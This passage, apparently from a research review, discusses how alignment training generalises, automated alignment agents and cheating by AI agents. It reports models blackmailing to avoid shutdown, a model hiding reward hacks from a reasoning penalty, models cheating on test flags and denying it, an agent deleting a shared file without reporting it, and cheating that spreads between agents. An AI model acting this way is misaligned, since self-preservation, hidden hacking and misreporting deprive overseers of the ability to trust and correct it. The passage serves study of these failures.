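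Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero unless the method improved all of them. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. Methods that significantly reduced the target model's general abilities didn't count.

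For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas each of the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result.

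For these behaviours, the optimiser was evidently not the main obstacle. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take about 75 hours of GPU time. About three quarters of the methods used text the target model had generated, which suggests these models already had good coverage of the desired behaviour.

Failed attempts can make a problem look harder to fix than it is. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and on three of them, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, including those three, after 6.4 hours on average.

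Chen and colleagues also tried a larger model. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some supervised training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best training set brought the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. That training set had only about 2,400 examples, while published open models have used 300,000 to more than a million comparisons. But the audit score from each attempt was also feedback, so the number of examples understates how much feedback the agent needed.

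The researchers chose failures that existing tests could measure, so these successes don't show that alignment in general is feasible to learn. When the agents used only one benchmark to guide their search, the improvement didn't generalise, though using several benchmarks seems to have reduced this problem. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

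Mistaken feedback is harder to detect. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that in research tasks people can't judge reliably, results could look convincing and still contain serious errors.

### Good conduct that didn't carry over

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Claude's training.

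They considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training on other tasks, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it had consisted of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas involved an AI agent that could use tools such as email. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories. One sign of this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. The safety training had worked well enough for chats but generalised poorly to agents.

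The researchers then compared several ways to fix the problem. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

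In the most efficient data set, users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave careful answers. None of the dilemmas were the AI's own. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the test as with 85 million tokens of transcripts like the test cases. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

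The 3% and 1% results show that training could find a policy that behaves well in these dilemmas, but they don't explain why the plain demonstrations did so little. Adding reasons may make the search easier, as intermediate steps do for repeated thresholds. Alternatively, many different policies may fit the plain demonstrations. A model could learn to overlook the chance to do harm, for example, instead of learning to reject it. Reasons would then help by providing information that identifies the right policy, not by reducing the computation needed to find it. Measuring misbehaviour on the training dilemmas as well as the test ones would help to distinguish these two possibilities. If the model still misbehaved on fresh dilemmas generated in the same way as its training set, it would not have learned even the narrow task.

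The results on other tests fit the second explanation better. Training directly on dilemmas like the test cases reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

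The study also contains an example of mistaken feedback. The researchers tried selecting the training transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used at the time, and this worked even worse than the selection that gave 15%. They think the reward model rated behaviour in such dilemmas inaccurately. If so, better optimisation against it would not have helped.

Changing what the model knows before alignment training can also improve generalisation. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In other experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. But Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

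### Training that rewards the wrong thing

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. The penalty could therefore reduce what the model wrote about reward hacking without reducing the reward hacking itself.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, talk about hacking stayed roughly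 constant.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about its hacks, not from mentioning fewer of them.

Gradient descent succeeded here in finding a policy that fitted the penalty better. The problem was the feedback, which didn't distinguish a model that had stopped cheating from one that had only stopped mentioning it. The comparison run supports this explanation for the change in wording, but it doesn't explain the increase in hacking, which the rewards for completing tasks may have caused.

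An automatic checker can make the same mistake on a larger scale. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes tests of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, which a model passes by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. In the other passes, they cheated, for example by looking up published solutions or reading the flag from the test system's files. If a developer rewarded every pass, 37% of the rewards would go to cheating.

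The same tests suggest that most of the models could already behave honestly. Instructions not to cheat, with explicit consequences in the strictest version, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% without any training. If instructions can produce honest attempts, developers can find and reward those attempts during training. This argument is weaker for the eight models that still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and for the four in which the instructions made cheating more common.

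### Differences between models

The security company Gray Swan compares how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the average rate for each of 20 models over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

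OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The low rates show that a trained model can avoid cheating in nearly all runs of these scenarios, so an efficient way to learn this behaviour must exist for at least some models. The high rates are much harder to interpret. Perhaps the developer didn't train the model against cheating, rewarded cheating by mistake, or trained it well but on tasks too different from these. Or the developer may have given good feedback and the optimiser failed. We can't tell which explanation is right from the cheating rates alone, because the models differ in size, data and training.

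A low rate on one set of tests is also weak evidence of a low rate on others. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The same models can behave very differently when they work in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's work was labeled "accepted", 94% of them cheated. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier work to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

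In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tested only agents without such a neighbour would have measured a cheating rate of only 2%. The experiments show that good behaviour in one setting may not extend to another, but they don't show why, because Vaid changed what the agents saw and not how developers had trained them. The models may have had no training for work in teams, or earlier feedback may have taught them to copy whatever a team accepts.
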